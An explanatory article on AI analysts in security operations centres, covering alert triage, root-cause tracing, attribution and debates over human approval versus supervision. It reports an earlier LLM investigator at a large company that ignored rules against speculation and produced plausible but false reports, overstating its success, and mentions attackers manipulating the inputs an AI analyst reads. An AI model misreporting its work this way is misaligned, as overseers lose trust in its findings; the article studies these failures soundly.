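# AI security analysts: from detecting anomalies to finding causes and naming attackers, and where people must still decide

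## What happens after an alert

An AI security analyst is a large language model (LLM) with tools for searching logs and threat reports. It does part of the work of a human analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a notice from a detector that some activity may be an attack. Security teams have used software to raise alerts for decades, and many now use AI to flag unusual activity. Using AI to investigate alerts is newer and much less settled. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, which generates alerts, from investigation, which means sorting the real alerts from the false ones and then working out everything the attacker did.

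### What a SOC sees

A SOC works from records. Each machine's operating system keeps system logs, which list the programs that started, the files they read or wrote, and the network connections they opened. Endpoint records come from security software on laptops and servers. Network records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects all of this in one place, compares it with rules and lists of known threats, and produces alerts.

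*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of AI systems in SOC work that includes these sources as well as helpdesk tickets. An employee's complaint that a shared drive won't open is also evidence, though it usually arrives later than the machine data. The plan also includes imperfect alerts, because real SIEM alerts can arrive late, be false or never arrive.

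Anand and colleagues simulated attacks on test machines and recorded the system logs. One three-minute recording ran to 1,782,760 lines and contained exactly one event of the kind the investigator had to find. Condensing the log to one line for each action by a program on a file or connection reduced it to 3,189 lines. None of those lines is labeled "theft", so an analyst still has to work out from thousands of small operations what somebody was doing.

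### One intrusion, five questions

In an invented case, Dana, a bookkeeper at an engineering firm, follows a link in an email to a copy of the firm's login page and types in her password. Three weeks later, at 02:14 on a Tuesday, an intruder uses that password to enter the firm's network through its remote-access service, which requires only a password. The intruder opens a file server, packs several thousand technical drawings into one archive, and uploads it to a commercial storage site. At 02:51 a detector raises an alert because Dana's account has sent out far more data than ever before.

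The SOC has the alert and none of the story. It faces five questions:

1. Is something unusual?
2. Is it an attack?
3. How did it happen, and how far did it reach?
4. Is it part of a campaign?
5. Who did it?

### From unusual to hostile

An anomaly is a departure from the normal pattern. To find one here, a detector needs the history of Dana's account and a way to compare tonight's activity with it. Tonight's activity is clearly anomalous, even if it has an ordinary explanation. Dana might be abroad and working to a deadline, or the IT department might be using her account to move the drawings to a new storage provider.

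Triage means deciding whether an alert is a real attack, a false alarm or something that needs more investigation. It requires evidence about purpose and permission that the account's history can't supply, such as a travel calendar, a record of planned IT work or a phone call to Dana. Even the phone call may not settle the question. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) describes an employee whose spreadsheet vanishes. Network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted the file, but she says she did nothing. She may be lying or have forgotten, or somebody may have tricked her or used her access, and the network record would be the same in each case.

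AI models can confuse the first two questions. Anand and colleagues tested five leading models and found that on most tasks the models reported a wide range of harmless activity as attacks. Their explanations for these false alarms relied on odd-looking names and high volumes of activity. The models appear to have correctly recognized that the activity was unusual and treated that as evidence of an attack.

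Three measures describe how well a system triages alerts. Suppose it examines 100 alerts, 10 of them real attacks, and flags 8 of the attacks and 9 of the 90 harmless alerts.

- The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

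The first two can look respectable while precision is poor, and precision falls further as real attacks become rarer among the alerts.

### How it happened and how far it reached

Root-cause analysis traces an intrusion back to the weakness and the first action that made it possible. Saying that the fake login page caused the theft means that the intruder would not have got in this way without it. The order of events can't establish that. If Dana's laptop had installed a software update at 01:50, for example, the update would have come shortly before the intrusion but had nothing to do with it. The investigator has to connect each event to the one that produced it, often using a provenance graph, which shows how processes, files and connections affected one another.

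Getting the cause wrong can leave the intruder with access. Changing Dana's password shuts the intruder out if she gave it to a fake page, but not if a hidden program on her laptop records what she types, because the program will capture the new password too. The login at 02:14 looks identical in both cases, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from her email, her browsing history and the laptop itself. If she opened that email on a computer at home, the firm may have no record of it. The SOC could still identify the weakness, a remote-access service that accepts a password alone, without ever finding out how the attack began.

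The reach of the intrusion is a separate matter, and Anand and colleagues built three of their four test tasks around it:

- Persistence is anything the intruder leaves behind to keep access, such as a program that starts whenever the machine does.
- Lateral movement is a step from one machine to another inside the network.
- Data exfiltration is the removal of data, and the investigator has to say which files left and when.

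In Dana's case, the alert partly reveals the third. The other two could easily come back negative, and a negative finding is only as reliable as the logs it is based on. For example, a finding that the intruder touched no other server means little if half the servers keep no logs.

### Whether it belongs to a campaign

A campaign here means a set of intrusions carried out by the same actor for a common purpose, but usage varies. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, applies the word to any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives, and it lists some campaigns whose actors nobody has identified. Cai and colleagues use it for coordinated activity across many machines, which could all belong to one victim. To find out whether Dana's case is part of a campaign as defined here, somebody has to compare it with intrusions at other organisations,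 because the firm's own logs don't contain enough information.

Much of that comparison relies on indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces of an attack, such as the address the intruder connected from, the domain name of the fake login page, or the hash of a malicious file (a short string computed from its contents, which works as a fingerprint). *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023) ranks these traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a ranking known in security as the Pyramid of Pain. File hashes are at the bottom, because even a trivial change to a file gives it a new hash. Above them come IP addresses, domain names, traces left on machines and networks, and the attacker's tools. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the attacker's habits of operation. Precision decreases toward the top, where a matching habit is much vaguer than a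 matching hash, which identifies one exact file.

No single indicator proves much. Paine et al. point out that a connection to a server known for controlling malware may be innocent, because the server may be a hijacked machine that still does its ordinary job. They also note that many attackers can use the same open-source malware. Matching file hashes at two victims may therefore come from different attackers.

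The common vocabulary for TTPs is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way an attacker carries out the technique. For Dana's intruder, the tactic is exfiltration, the technique is uploading to a web storage service, and the procedure is the particular program, settings and naming of the archive. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary business and cloud systems in the current version, dated October 13, 2026, and 182 groups and 61 campaigns across the whole catalogue.

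Many intruders use the same few techniques, so a shared technique is weak evidence of a shared author. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has rules that account for this. Two related events, such as malware infections with the same hash at two banks, are normally enough for it to open an "activity cluster", a provisional grouping that needn't have a known author or purpose. Before concluding that a single actor is behind a cluster, its analysts examine the exact commands and configurations as well as the general ATT&CK labels, and they normally watch the activity for at least six months. To call activity a campaign, they must also understand what the intruders were after.

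### Who did it

Attribution is a claim about who is behind an intrusion, and people make it at three levels. The lowest links the intrusion to a campaign, the next links it to a known group, and the highest names the person, company or state responsible.

The SolarWinds case shows all three. Intruders hid malicious code in a routine update of SolarWinds' network-management software, which went out to thousands of organisations, and investigators discovered the operation in December 2020. According to MITRE, industry reports at first used labels such as UNC2452, NOBELIUM and Dark Halo to group the activity without identifying who was behind it. MITRE's entry now assigns the campaign to APT29, a group already known from earlier operations. In April 2021 the US and UK governments named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as the perpetrator.

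MITRE defines a group as a cluster of activity that the security community tracks under a common name, and warns that different organisations' definitions overlap only partly and can disagree about specific activity. So linking Dana's case to a known group means that the intrusion resembles a set of earlier ones, but doesn't yet establish who carried it out or who ordered it. Before giving a group a permanent name, Unit 42 wants several pieces of evidence about each of the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims, drawn from multiple reliable sources.

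The top level has its own complications, which Lin illustrates with a scenario. A US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from the computer of an eighty-four-year-old woman in Arkansas, which an intruder in Greece has taken over. The intruder is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is friends with a Russian intelligence officer, who recently complained to him about the San Francisco site. An analyst could truthfully attribute the attack to the machine in Arkansas or to the man in Greece. Whether the analyst could also attribute it to the Russian state depends on how the officer's complaint is interpreted and on what counts as responsibility. Lin thinks the right kind of answer depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Identifying the machine is enough to block the traffic, but sanctions require a responsible party.

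Lin notes that forensics alone can't establish who was at a keyboard, since anybody might be using a stolen login. Dana's case has this problem because every log entry from that night carries her name. Government investigators therefore bring in other material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, they start with the attacker's techniques and malware, look for the infrastructure behind the attack, and combine this with analysis of the attacker's intent. Lin adds human sources, intercepted communications and geopolitics, but a private SOC has little of this material.

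Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, expect uncertainty to grow as an inquiry moves from technical questions to political ones. Traces on a machine can show how the intruder got in, but working out the motive requires competing hypotheses and judgement in choosing between them. Rid and Buchanan also warn that more forensic detail doesn't necessarily make the larger questions easier to answer. This matters for AI analysts, whose most obvious advantage is that they can read a great many logs.

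### How an AI analyst works

The model receives the alert as text, with instructions and a list of tools it may use. It writes a query, perhaps for every sign-in by Dana's account over the past month. Other software runs the query on the log database and returns the matching records. The model reads them and writes the next query, perhaps for other accounts that signed in from the same address. This repeats until the model gives a verdict with its reasons or reaches a limit on the number of steps. ExCyTIn-Bench, a test that Anand and colleagues describe, gives models this kind of access to a database of logs from Microsoft services and has them answer questions about an incident. AuditBench, which Anand and colleagues built, supplies a chosen set of log lines around a known starting point, so it measures how well a model reads evidence more than how well it searches for it. Searching matters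 in practice because a model that never queries the file server's logs will miss what happened there. For the fourth and fifth questions, the model also needs a tool that reaches beyond the firm's own logs, such as a search of published threat reports.

### Approval and supervision

Suppose the AI analyst concludes at 02:55 that an intruder controls Dana's account. The next step is containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by disabling an account or isolating a computer. Under human approval, the intruder keeps access until a person reads the case and agrees to disable the account, which could take a while at that hour. Under human supervision, the system disables the account at once, and a person can stop or reverse the action. This saves time, but if the analyst is wrong, Dana can't work until somebody notices. Supervision also relies on the action being reversible. A SOC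 can restore an account in minutes, but a public accusation against a foreign government is very hard to take back.

Cai and colleagues describe current good practice as treating AI models as tools for human analysts. They designed their own test for a different arrangement, in which AI systems do the whole job and people only supervise.

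## The main views on how much to delegate

Security teams are divided between these two arrangements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. It found that 30% of teams let AI agents (AI analysts that can also take action) act with high or full autonomy. Another 23% let them act within set limits, and 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Strike48, the company behind the survey, sells a platform for such agents.

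There are three main views on how much to delegate. Some want AI to investigate every alert and contain attacks itself. Others would let it act freely only where a mistake does little harm, and a third camp wants it to gather evidence while people make the decisions. Most of those who argue for these views in public work for companies that sell security products or services. Their positions are also closer than their slogans suggest. (The slogans usually call human approval "human in the loop" and human supervision "human on the loop".)

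### Letting AI investigate and contain

The case for delegating investigation to AI starts with the volume of alerts. N-able, which runs a SOC for other businesses, processed 909,155 alerts in 2025, about two a minute, according to its *State of the SOC Report* (2026). People can't investigate properly at that rate, so they skim the alerts and put aside the ones marked low-severity. Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, argues in a contributed article in The Hacker News that this is how missed alerts turn into breaches. Its product investigates every alert on arrival and gives a person the verdict to review. Prophet reports its own accuracy as consistently above 98%.

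Ledesma (2026), who heads N-able's detection and response service, argues in *The SOC Is No Longer Human-First, And That Changes Everything* that investigating everything also makes it possible to combine pieces of evidence that look weak in isolation. Attackers often use tools already on the machine, such as PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. An odd PowerShell command could easily come from an administrator, but the same command alongside suspicious network lookups and an unfamiliar process is much harder to explain as routine work. N-able describes an attack at 5 a.m. on December 25 that began with password guessing against a remote-access service and continued with credential theft and malicious scheduled tasks. Its SOC connected the signals and contained the attack in under ten minutes.

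The case for letting AI contain attacks without human approval rests on speed. The most careful version is in The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, which argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand an attack to almost nothing, but if a person must then decide what to do, the whole cycle still runs at that person's pace. An attacker who has removed that step will be faster. The article applies this argument only to a specific class of decisions, and accepts that in routine work AI can make suggestions and people can decide.

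Aubley, chief executive of the autonomous-defence vendor Sevii, wants systems to respond "without a human in the loop". Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident-response company Mandiant and later Armadin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a human in the loop would make defence too slow. Berrey (2025) quotes Mandia in *Speed Is a Trap* and thinks removing the human leads to corporate catastrophe, but agrees that people can't keep up with the volume of alerts.

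Some large customers share the impatience. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports on a March panel at RSAC, a security industry conference, where Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, said that companies already rely least on the controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop isn't a long-term solution for operations at scale. Her counterpart at PayPal, Shaun Khalfan, said his company had given up human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". Smith and Khalfan are buyers, so their opinions carry more weight than those of fellow panellist Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud and called human approval too slow against an attack by AI agents. The argument also predates today's AI analysts. In *AI*, Carsten Maple, an academic, and Milad Aslaner disagreed several years ago. Maple expected more attacks than people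 could respond to, while Aslaner expected the SOC to become more relevant than ever.

Few advocates want autonomy without exceptions. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promotes the company's software for systems that go from detection to containment "at machine speed", but it also tells customers to require human approval for high-impact actions. Ledesma reserves high-impact decisions for people too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"* reports that Joe Slowik of Dataminr, an alerting company, told a June 2026 conference that processes with a human in the loop can't match attackers' timescales. He then said that people would still make the decisions, with AI assisting them.

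It's hard to tell how fast attackers are, partly because sources measure different intervals. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. The drop is a good reason to patch faster, but it doesn't show how long a SOC has between an alert and serious damage. TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, written by the chief executive of the security company Mitiga, is more relevant to that question. It describes live demonstrations at RSAC in which attackers using AI went from first access to full control of a network domain in less than a minute. If real attacks ran at that pace, even an AI analyst working through a dozen queries could be too late.

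Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) accepts that AI will give attackers speed and scale, but leaves open how the benefits will divide between attack and defence. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that attacks at machine speed are nothing new and that the defences that prevent even the fastest of them don't require AI. WannaCry, the ransomware worm that MalwareTech stopped in 2017, already spread from machine to machine by itself.

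Vendors' systems partly support MalwareTech's view. Microsoft describes a design in which fixed, policy-bound controls block known attack patterns in real time, without deliberation. N-able disabled 73,401 accounts in 2025, and its containment relies heavily on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs predefined sequences of steps. So SOCs already contain attacks at machine speed when somebody has anticipated the pattern. Letting a language model choose the response when no rule covers the situation is a much bigger step, and the speed of existing automation is only weak evidence that it would go well.

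### Letting consequence set the limits

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the software company Dariel, argues in an IT-Online article that how far an action is automated should depend on its consequences. Firewalls have long blocked traffic on their own, but generative AI can also read context and choose between actions, so somebody has to decide in advance what it may do without asking. Under his principle, an AI analyst could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because the effect is limited and easy to undo. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation, or change who has access to what.

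Slankamenac accepts much of the argument from speed. If every step needs a click, he says, a company can automate the whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person. He'd rather people used their judgement to set the limits and approve the most important decisions. He also accepts that there will be mistakes. In his example, a company's leaders decide which processes can tolerate an agent acting immediately, knowing that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be false positives that somebody has to reverse by hand. At N-able's volume, that would mean roughly 730 to 1,470 accounts disabled by mistake in a year.

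Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which sells managed detection to more than 60,000 customers, takes a similar position in PCQuest. He says some decisions need approval and others need only supervision. If an action could disrupt essential systems, a person should be able to review, interrupt or redirect it. He recommends reviewing the system's completed investigations during the first 90 to 180 days. But he would allow some precautions before an investigation is finished, because for some organisations a reversible restriction is better than letting a possible attack continue.

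In Dana's case, isolating her laptop, a standard example of a reversible action, would do nothing against an intruder who has her password and is working from somewhere else. Disabling her account would work, but it changes who has access to what, which Slankamenac treats as a reason for more caution. Bugal mentions an intermediate option, stopping a user from opening more sessions while analysts investigate, but that wouldn't necessarily end the intruder's existing session.

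The principle is also hard to apply to the most common decision, closing an alert. Closing is reversible in that anybody can reopen the case, but if the alert was a real attack, nobody may have a reason to look at it again, and the intruder keeps access. At Sophos, automated functions review, resolve and close more than half of all cases. Bugal says that several systems assess the evidence and that uncertain cases may go to a senior analyst. These checks help with uncertain cases, but not with an attack that the software confidently classifies as harmless.

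Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues that a system needs context, tight limits, reversible actions and transparency before anyone can trust it to act, and warns that without a clear picture of the organisation's machines, AI defence becomes "automated guesswork". The academic paper *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes a five-level scale from fully manual work to minimal human oversight. At one intermediate level, the AI waits for approval of critical actions, and at the next it carries out defined tasks alone and involves analysts only in exceptional cases.

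Supervision can't work if people don't know that the system is acting. In a SANS Internet Storm Center podcast, a security practitioner recalls a phishing alert that became an emergency when analysts saw that the identity of the employee who had clicked was appearing on machines across the company. The matter reached directors and vice-presidents before the team discovered that the activity came from Microsoft's automatic attack disruption tool, which nobody on the team had known was switched on.

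### Keeping the decision with people

Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant thinks full autonomy is the wrong goal. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, he supports using AI for triage, summaries, attack timelines and suggested responses, as long as people remain accountable for decisions and control their execution. BlueVoyant has an interest in this view because it sells security operations in which its own analysts do part of the work.

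His main argument is that the context needed to understand an alert is scattered across many tools, and some of it may not exist. He gives the example of a firewall update that breaks a parser, the software that turns raw logs into searchable records. Months of records could be missing, and people then have to reconstruct the events. Even companies that sell AI for SOCs concede this. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say*, Yonni Shelmerdine of Vega Security says that if the data is gone, no AI "will be able to help".

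But missing records hamper people too. Bugal observes that an application that fails to log important events may leave the whole organisation without the evidence it needs. Petrillo's argument is strongest where people can get information elsewhere, for example by phoning Dana or asking a colleague whether the IT department is moving drawings tonight. The human advantage would shrink if a company gave its AI analyst access to travel calendars and records of planned work, so the argument depends on how most SOCs are set up today and could weaken with time.

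The argument from accountability doesn't depend on the quality of the data. Keven Knight, the chief executive of Talion, another provider of security operations as a service, says that security decisions carry accountability that "cannot be transferred". Leehealey, an executive at Strike48, quotes him in an article about AI agents that prepare context for analysts. Even a very accurate AI would make some mistakes, and somebody at the company would still have to answer for them.

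Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. An executive who authorises an AI analyst to isolate laptops, knowing how often it will be wrong, can be accountable for that policy. Slankamenac's proposal relies on this. But it is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully answer for thousands of decisions they never saw. Requiring approval has a similar weakness, because a person who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day may not be exercising much judgement. The Cipher Brief asks whether the people supposedly in the loop provide real oversight or are there in name only.

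Petrillo and Knight have some support among buyers and even at companies that sell security software. David Boda, who is responsible for security at Nationwide Building Society, told a March 2026 panel that he wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, but that he considers it part of his job to make that possible later. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist at Google Cloud, classes autonomous response to intrusions as "plausible but risky".

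Forrester's *The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream* makes the more sweeping claim that a machine working within constraints will always be open to attack. ITPro's *Forrester* attributes this claim to the analyst Allie Mellen, who contrasts security with chess. Both players in chess accept a finite set of rules, but attackers break rules, including the ones that defensive technology is built around. Mellen wrote this some years ago about machine learning in general. It applies well to software that follows a fixed playbook, but less obviously to a language model that can interpret an unfamiliar sequence of events. How well a model does that has to be tested, because an analogy with chess can't settle it.

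### Whether attribution is a task that models can learn

A company can disable Dana's account without knowing who the intruder is, so it could let AI contain attacks all night and still refuse to let it accuse a government. There is therefore a separate dispute about attribution, over whether a model can learn to do it at all.

Some researchers treat attribution as classification, or choosing the right label from a list of candidates. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) breaks the work into tasks of this sort. For example, the model links an intrusion to an actor by picking the one whose past tactics, techniques and procedures match the observed techniques, and to a campaign by picking from a set of campaign labels. It also checks for false flags, which are evidence that somebody planted or imitated to incriminate someone else, by answering yes or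 no to whether a trace is intentionally misleading.

The best argument for this approach is that attackers have habits, analysts have written thousands of reports about them, and a model can compare a new intrusion with far more of those reports than a person can remember. *AURA* (2025) uses several cooperating language-model agents that retrieve threat intelligence before reasoning about who was responsible. *CyLens* (2025) instead trains models specifically for threat intelligence, and reports that one of them named the threat actor with 83.74% accuracy, compared with 40.31% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. If specialised training can double accuracy, a good part of the task seems learnable.

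Sceptics doubt that a correct label identifies the attacker. Lin's point about stolen logins and Rid and Buchanan's about motives apply to a model as much as to a human analyst, because reading more logs doesn't show who was at the keyboard or why. A more recent worry is that attackers' habits, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), may stop being distinctive. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) is subtitled *the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution* (an APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable and patient attacker, often one working for a state).

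The two sides are partly talking about different levels of attribution. Matching an intrusion to a known group is a comparison, and a model might become very good at it. Naming the person or state behind the group requires evidence that may not be in the logs or the reports. Even when matching intrusions to groups, the answers available for training are mostly earlier attributions by human analysts, so a high score could mean only that the model agrees with them, including where they were wrong. A model that has to choose from a fixed list also can't give the right answer when the attacker is new.

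### What the disagreements turn on

The accuracy of AI investigation matters most to those who want to remove human approval. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggested to IT Brew logging every decision the AI makes, having a person judge whether they would have made the same one, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100%. This test is a sensible start, but if the AI and the reviewer make the same mistake, it counts as a success. Most alerts are also easy to judge, so near-perfect agreement overall could hide poor performance on the few that are real attacks.

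It is still unclear how often a model names the right attacker when the answer isn't already in a published report, and whether it declines to answer when the evidence is too weak.

Both kinds of accuracy could fall sharply against an attacker who tries to deceive the system. Ledesma warns that attackers who manipulate an AI system's inputs could hide inside the system meant to detect them. Slankamenac makes a similar point about the emails, tickets and web pages that an AI analyst reads, since an attacker may have written some of them. Accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't show how accurate a system would be under such attacks.

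Those who want people to decide rely on reviewers to catch the AI's errors. But a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary might well accept a mistaken verdict, and may not have time to look further. Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner, doubts that employees can keep up with how fast companies are building agents, and proposes using other agents to monitor them. He expects that to come further in the future, and people would then have to decide whether to trust the monitoring agents.

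Finally, somebody has to compare the harm from delay with the harm from a wrong action. The intruder had already taken the drawings by the time the alert about Dana's account appeared, so acting at 02:55 could only prevent whatever came next, which might be nothing or might be ransomware across the whole firm. Locking Dana out by mistake could make her miss a deadline, whereas wrongly shutting down a system at a hospital or a power company could endanger people. Two organisations could therefore agree on every error rate and still have good reason to delegate different amounts.

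## Can AI reconstruct how an intrusion happened?

Root-cause analysis starts from an alert and traces each event back to whatever produced it, until no earlier event can be found. Software has done part of this tracing since 2003, when King and Chen published a program called BackTracker. Language models are now taking over some of the work that used to need a human analyst, and one large internet company has used them on tens of thousands of alerts.

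### Searching backwards through a graph

In a provenance graph, each node is a program, a file or a network address. Each arrow is a timestamped record of an event, and it points from the thing that had an effect to the thing it affected. When a program reads a file, for example, the arrow runs from the file to the program.

Suppose Tom, an engineer at Dana's firm, opens a quotation that came by email. The document contains a macro (a small program inside the file), which starts PowerShell and uses it to steal drawings. The logs of Tom's computer give a graph with eight nodes and eight arrows:

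| Time | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Mail server | Mail program | The server delivers a message |
| 09:14 | Mail program | quote.docm | The mail program saves the attachment |
| 09:15 | quote.docm | Word | Word reads the file |
| 09:16 | Word | PowerShell | Word starts PowerShell |
| 09:21 | Drawings folder | PowerShell | PowerShell reads the drawings |
| 09:26 | PowerShell | out.zip | PowerShell writes an archive |
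| 09:31 | out.zip | PowerShell | PowerShell reads the archive |
| 09:32 | PowerShell | Outside address | PowerShell uploads the data, which raises the alert |

To explain an event that leaves a node, the search collects every earlier event that entered that node, then does the same for each event it collected. Three events entered PowerShell before the upload at 09:32. The archive leads back to PowerShell itself, and the search stops at the drawings because these logs don't record who made them. The arrow from Word leads back through quote.docm and the mail program to the mail server. So the first recorded action is the delivery of the email at 09:12.

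The table leaves out nearly everything that makes this hard. Tom's mail program has probably been running for days. By 09:14 it might have received 3,000 messages and opened several thousand files, all before it saved the attachment. The log shows what the program read and wrote but not which input led to which output, so the search has to keep all of those inputs. Each further step back multiplies the number of nodes. If each node had 20 earlier inputs, four steps would reach 20<sup>4</sup>, or 160,000, nodes. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

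Missing records cause the opposite problem. Without the 09:16 record, nothing connects PowerShell to Word, so the search would find the theft and stop there, without reaching the email. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this happens. A logging system may discard or merge file records because there are too many, an attacker may erase evidence, or the file may have come from a USB stick that somebody has since removed. Sometimes the log includes the event but omits the program's name.

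### What a language model changes

A conventional backward search can only follow arrows, but a language model can also read the text in the records, including file names, web addresses and command lines (the full instructions that start programs). If PowerShell's command line mentions quote.docm, the model can hypothesize that the document launched PowerShell, even though the 09:16 record is missing. It can then test this by searching for any record of a file with that name. If the mail program saved quote.docm two minutes earlier, that supports the hypothesis. If the file has been on the computer for two years, the model should probably look for another explanation.

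The same ability helps with dependency explosion. If only one of 3,000 messages had an attachment called quote.docm, the model can discard the rest without tracing them.

However, some links in the chain now rest on inference, where a conventional search would have required a record. A wrong inference early on can also misdirect the rest of the investigation. *ProvAgent (2026)* tries to limit this by dividing the work among several agents. One agent, the Leader, proposes falsifiable hypotheses about missing stages of the attack, and others look for evidence against them. This is a sensible precaution, but agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

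### SherAgent and the workflow it replaced

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of this method in daily use. They built SherAgent with the SOC of an internet company that serves billions of users. They don't name the company, but three of them work for Tencent.

The company already had a language model investigating alerts. The model had tools for querying logs, and its instructions listed the main ways an attacker might get in and specified a report format. They also required every stage to be based on actual logs and prohibited speculation, but the model still speculated. When people audited its work in January 2026, they could verify only 64.7% of its investigations as successful, far fewer than the system had reported. Most of the difference came from plausible reports that were factually wrong.

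Li and colleagues reviewed nearly 200 of the failures by hand. The model often requested every field in the logs, which made the useful records hard to find among irrelevant ones. It also set unreasonable conditions in its queries and had no good way to revise a query that returned nothing. Sometimes it had adequate evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion.

SherAgent gives the model much less freedom:

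1. The model reads the alert and fills in a query template for program, file or network activity, adding details such as a name and a time range.
2. The database returns matching records, and the model keeps up to three that seem most likely to advance the investigation.
3. The software adds them to a tree, which marks each branch as new, in progress or finished. If the logs contain no direct link, it labels the connection a "potential correlation".
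4. The model checks the whole tree and removes branches that don't have a valid causal connection.
5. It compares the result with conditions for five kinds of entry: a downloaded file, exploitation of a software flaw, password guessing, remote execution through security software, and a poisoned supply chain.
6. If one of them fits, the investigation ends with a report. Otherwise the model picks another branch, and if none are left, the system records a failure.

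When a query finds nothing, the model widens it in set ways, such as removing the file extension or searching the parent folder. In one case, a Python program had contacted a malicious address, but the logs had no record of Python running its script. A conventional search would have ended at Explorer, the Windows file manager. SherAgent found a command line showing that somebody had renamed a text file to make the script. A search for the text file also ended at Explorer, and removing the extension didn't help. A search of the file's parent folder found a zip archive and the program that had downloaded it.

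### How accurate it is

Li and colleagues compared SherAgent with the company's earlier workflow and three academic systems on 175 cases with enough evidence to be solved. A system succeeded if it identified the correct entry point. The academic systems don't rely on a language model to choose each query. DepImpact follows arrows backwards and weights them to filter out irrelevant nodes, while ATLAS and OCR-APT use training data to pick out suspicious ones. Li and colleagues ran the two systems that let a language model direct the search three times on the cases, so the table gives a range for them.

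| System | Solved, complete logs (50 cases) | Solved, missing records (125 cases) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SherAgent | 48–50 | 110–113 | 92.2% |
| Earlier workflow | 37–41 | 65–74 | 61.1% |
| DepImpact | 50 | 0 | 28.5% |
| OCR-APT | 13 | 26 | 22.3% |
| ATLAS | 22 | 9 | 17.7% |

DepImpact, published in 2022, found the right entry point in all 50 cases with complete logs. That result makes it look better than it was, because the academic systems got credit if the right answer was anywhere in their output, and DepImpact also gave wrong answers or no valid answer in 166 of the 175 cases. An analyst would still have had to work out which answer to believe. But the result does show that SherAgent's advantage comes from its language model, which helps it cross gaps in the logs and settle on one answer.

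A language model without this structure did much worse. Even with complete logs, the earlier workflow missed at least nine cases in every run. The workflow's design affected the results more than the choice of model did. SherAgent solved 85.1% to 92.2% of cases with four models, while the earlier workflow never solved more than 61.1% with the same four.

Missing records broke the chain in 125 of the 175 test cases, compared with 11.4% of the company's cases overall. If the test had matched that proportion, SherAgent's success rate would have been about 98%. That is reasonably close to its record in production, where it has processed 53,849 alerts. The SOC's analysts check ten results a day and have confirmed more than 96% of the 980 they have checked. Both success rates come from people who built or use the system, and outsiders can't examine the data.

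SherAgent also sometimes names an entry point when the evidence needed to find it is missing. In a separate set of 25 such cases, it did so in two or three per run, compared with 17 to 22 for the earlier workflow. The comparison is unfair to the earlier workflow, because Li and colleagues picked cases for which it had already invented an answer. But even SherAgent's rate, about one in ten, is a problem for an analyst who can't tell which reports name an unsupported entry point. Its three runs agreed in 88.5% of cases, so repeating an investigation would expose some of the errors, but not those it makes every time.

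When harmless activity triggers an alert, a model looking for an attack may invent one. *LODESTONE (2026)* describes a system that starts from suspicious points in a provenance graph and links them to published threat reports. In 22 investigations of harmless activity, 15 of the system's 44 reports (34%) described an attack that had not happened, compared with 36% to 86% of reports from general-purpose agents. The harm from these false reports depends on how many alerts are false, which the next section covers.

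In 61.8% of SherAgent's incorrect results, the company had already deleted the relevant logs because their retention period had expired. Irrelevant records account for another 33.8%, and unsupported judgements by the model for only 3.6%. A company might therefore improve its investigations more by keeping its logs longer than by buying a better model.

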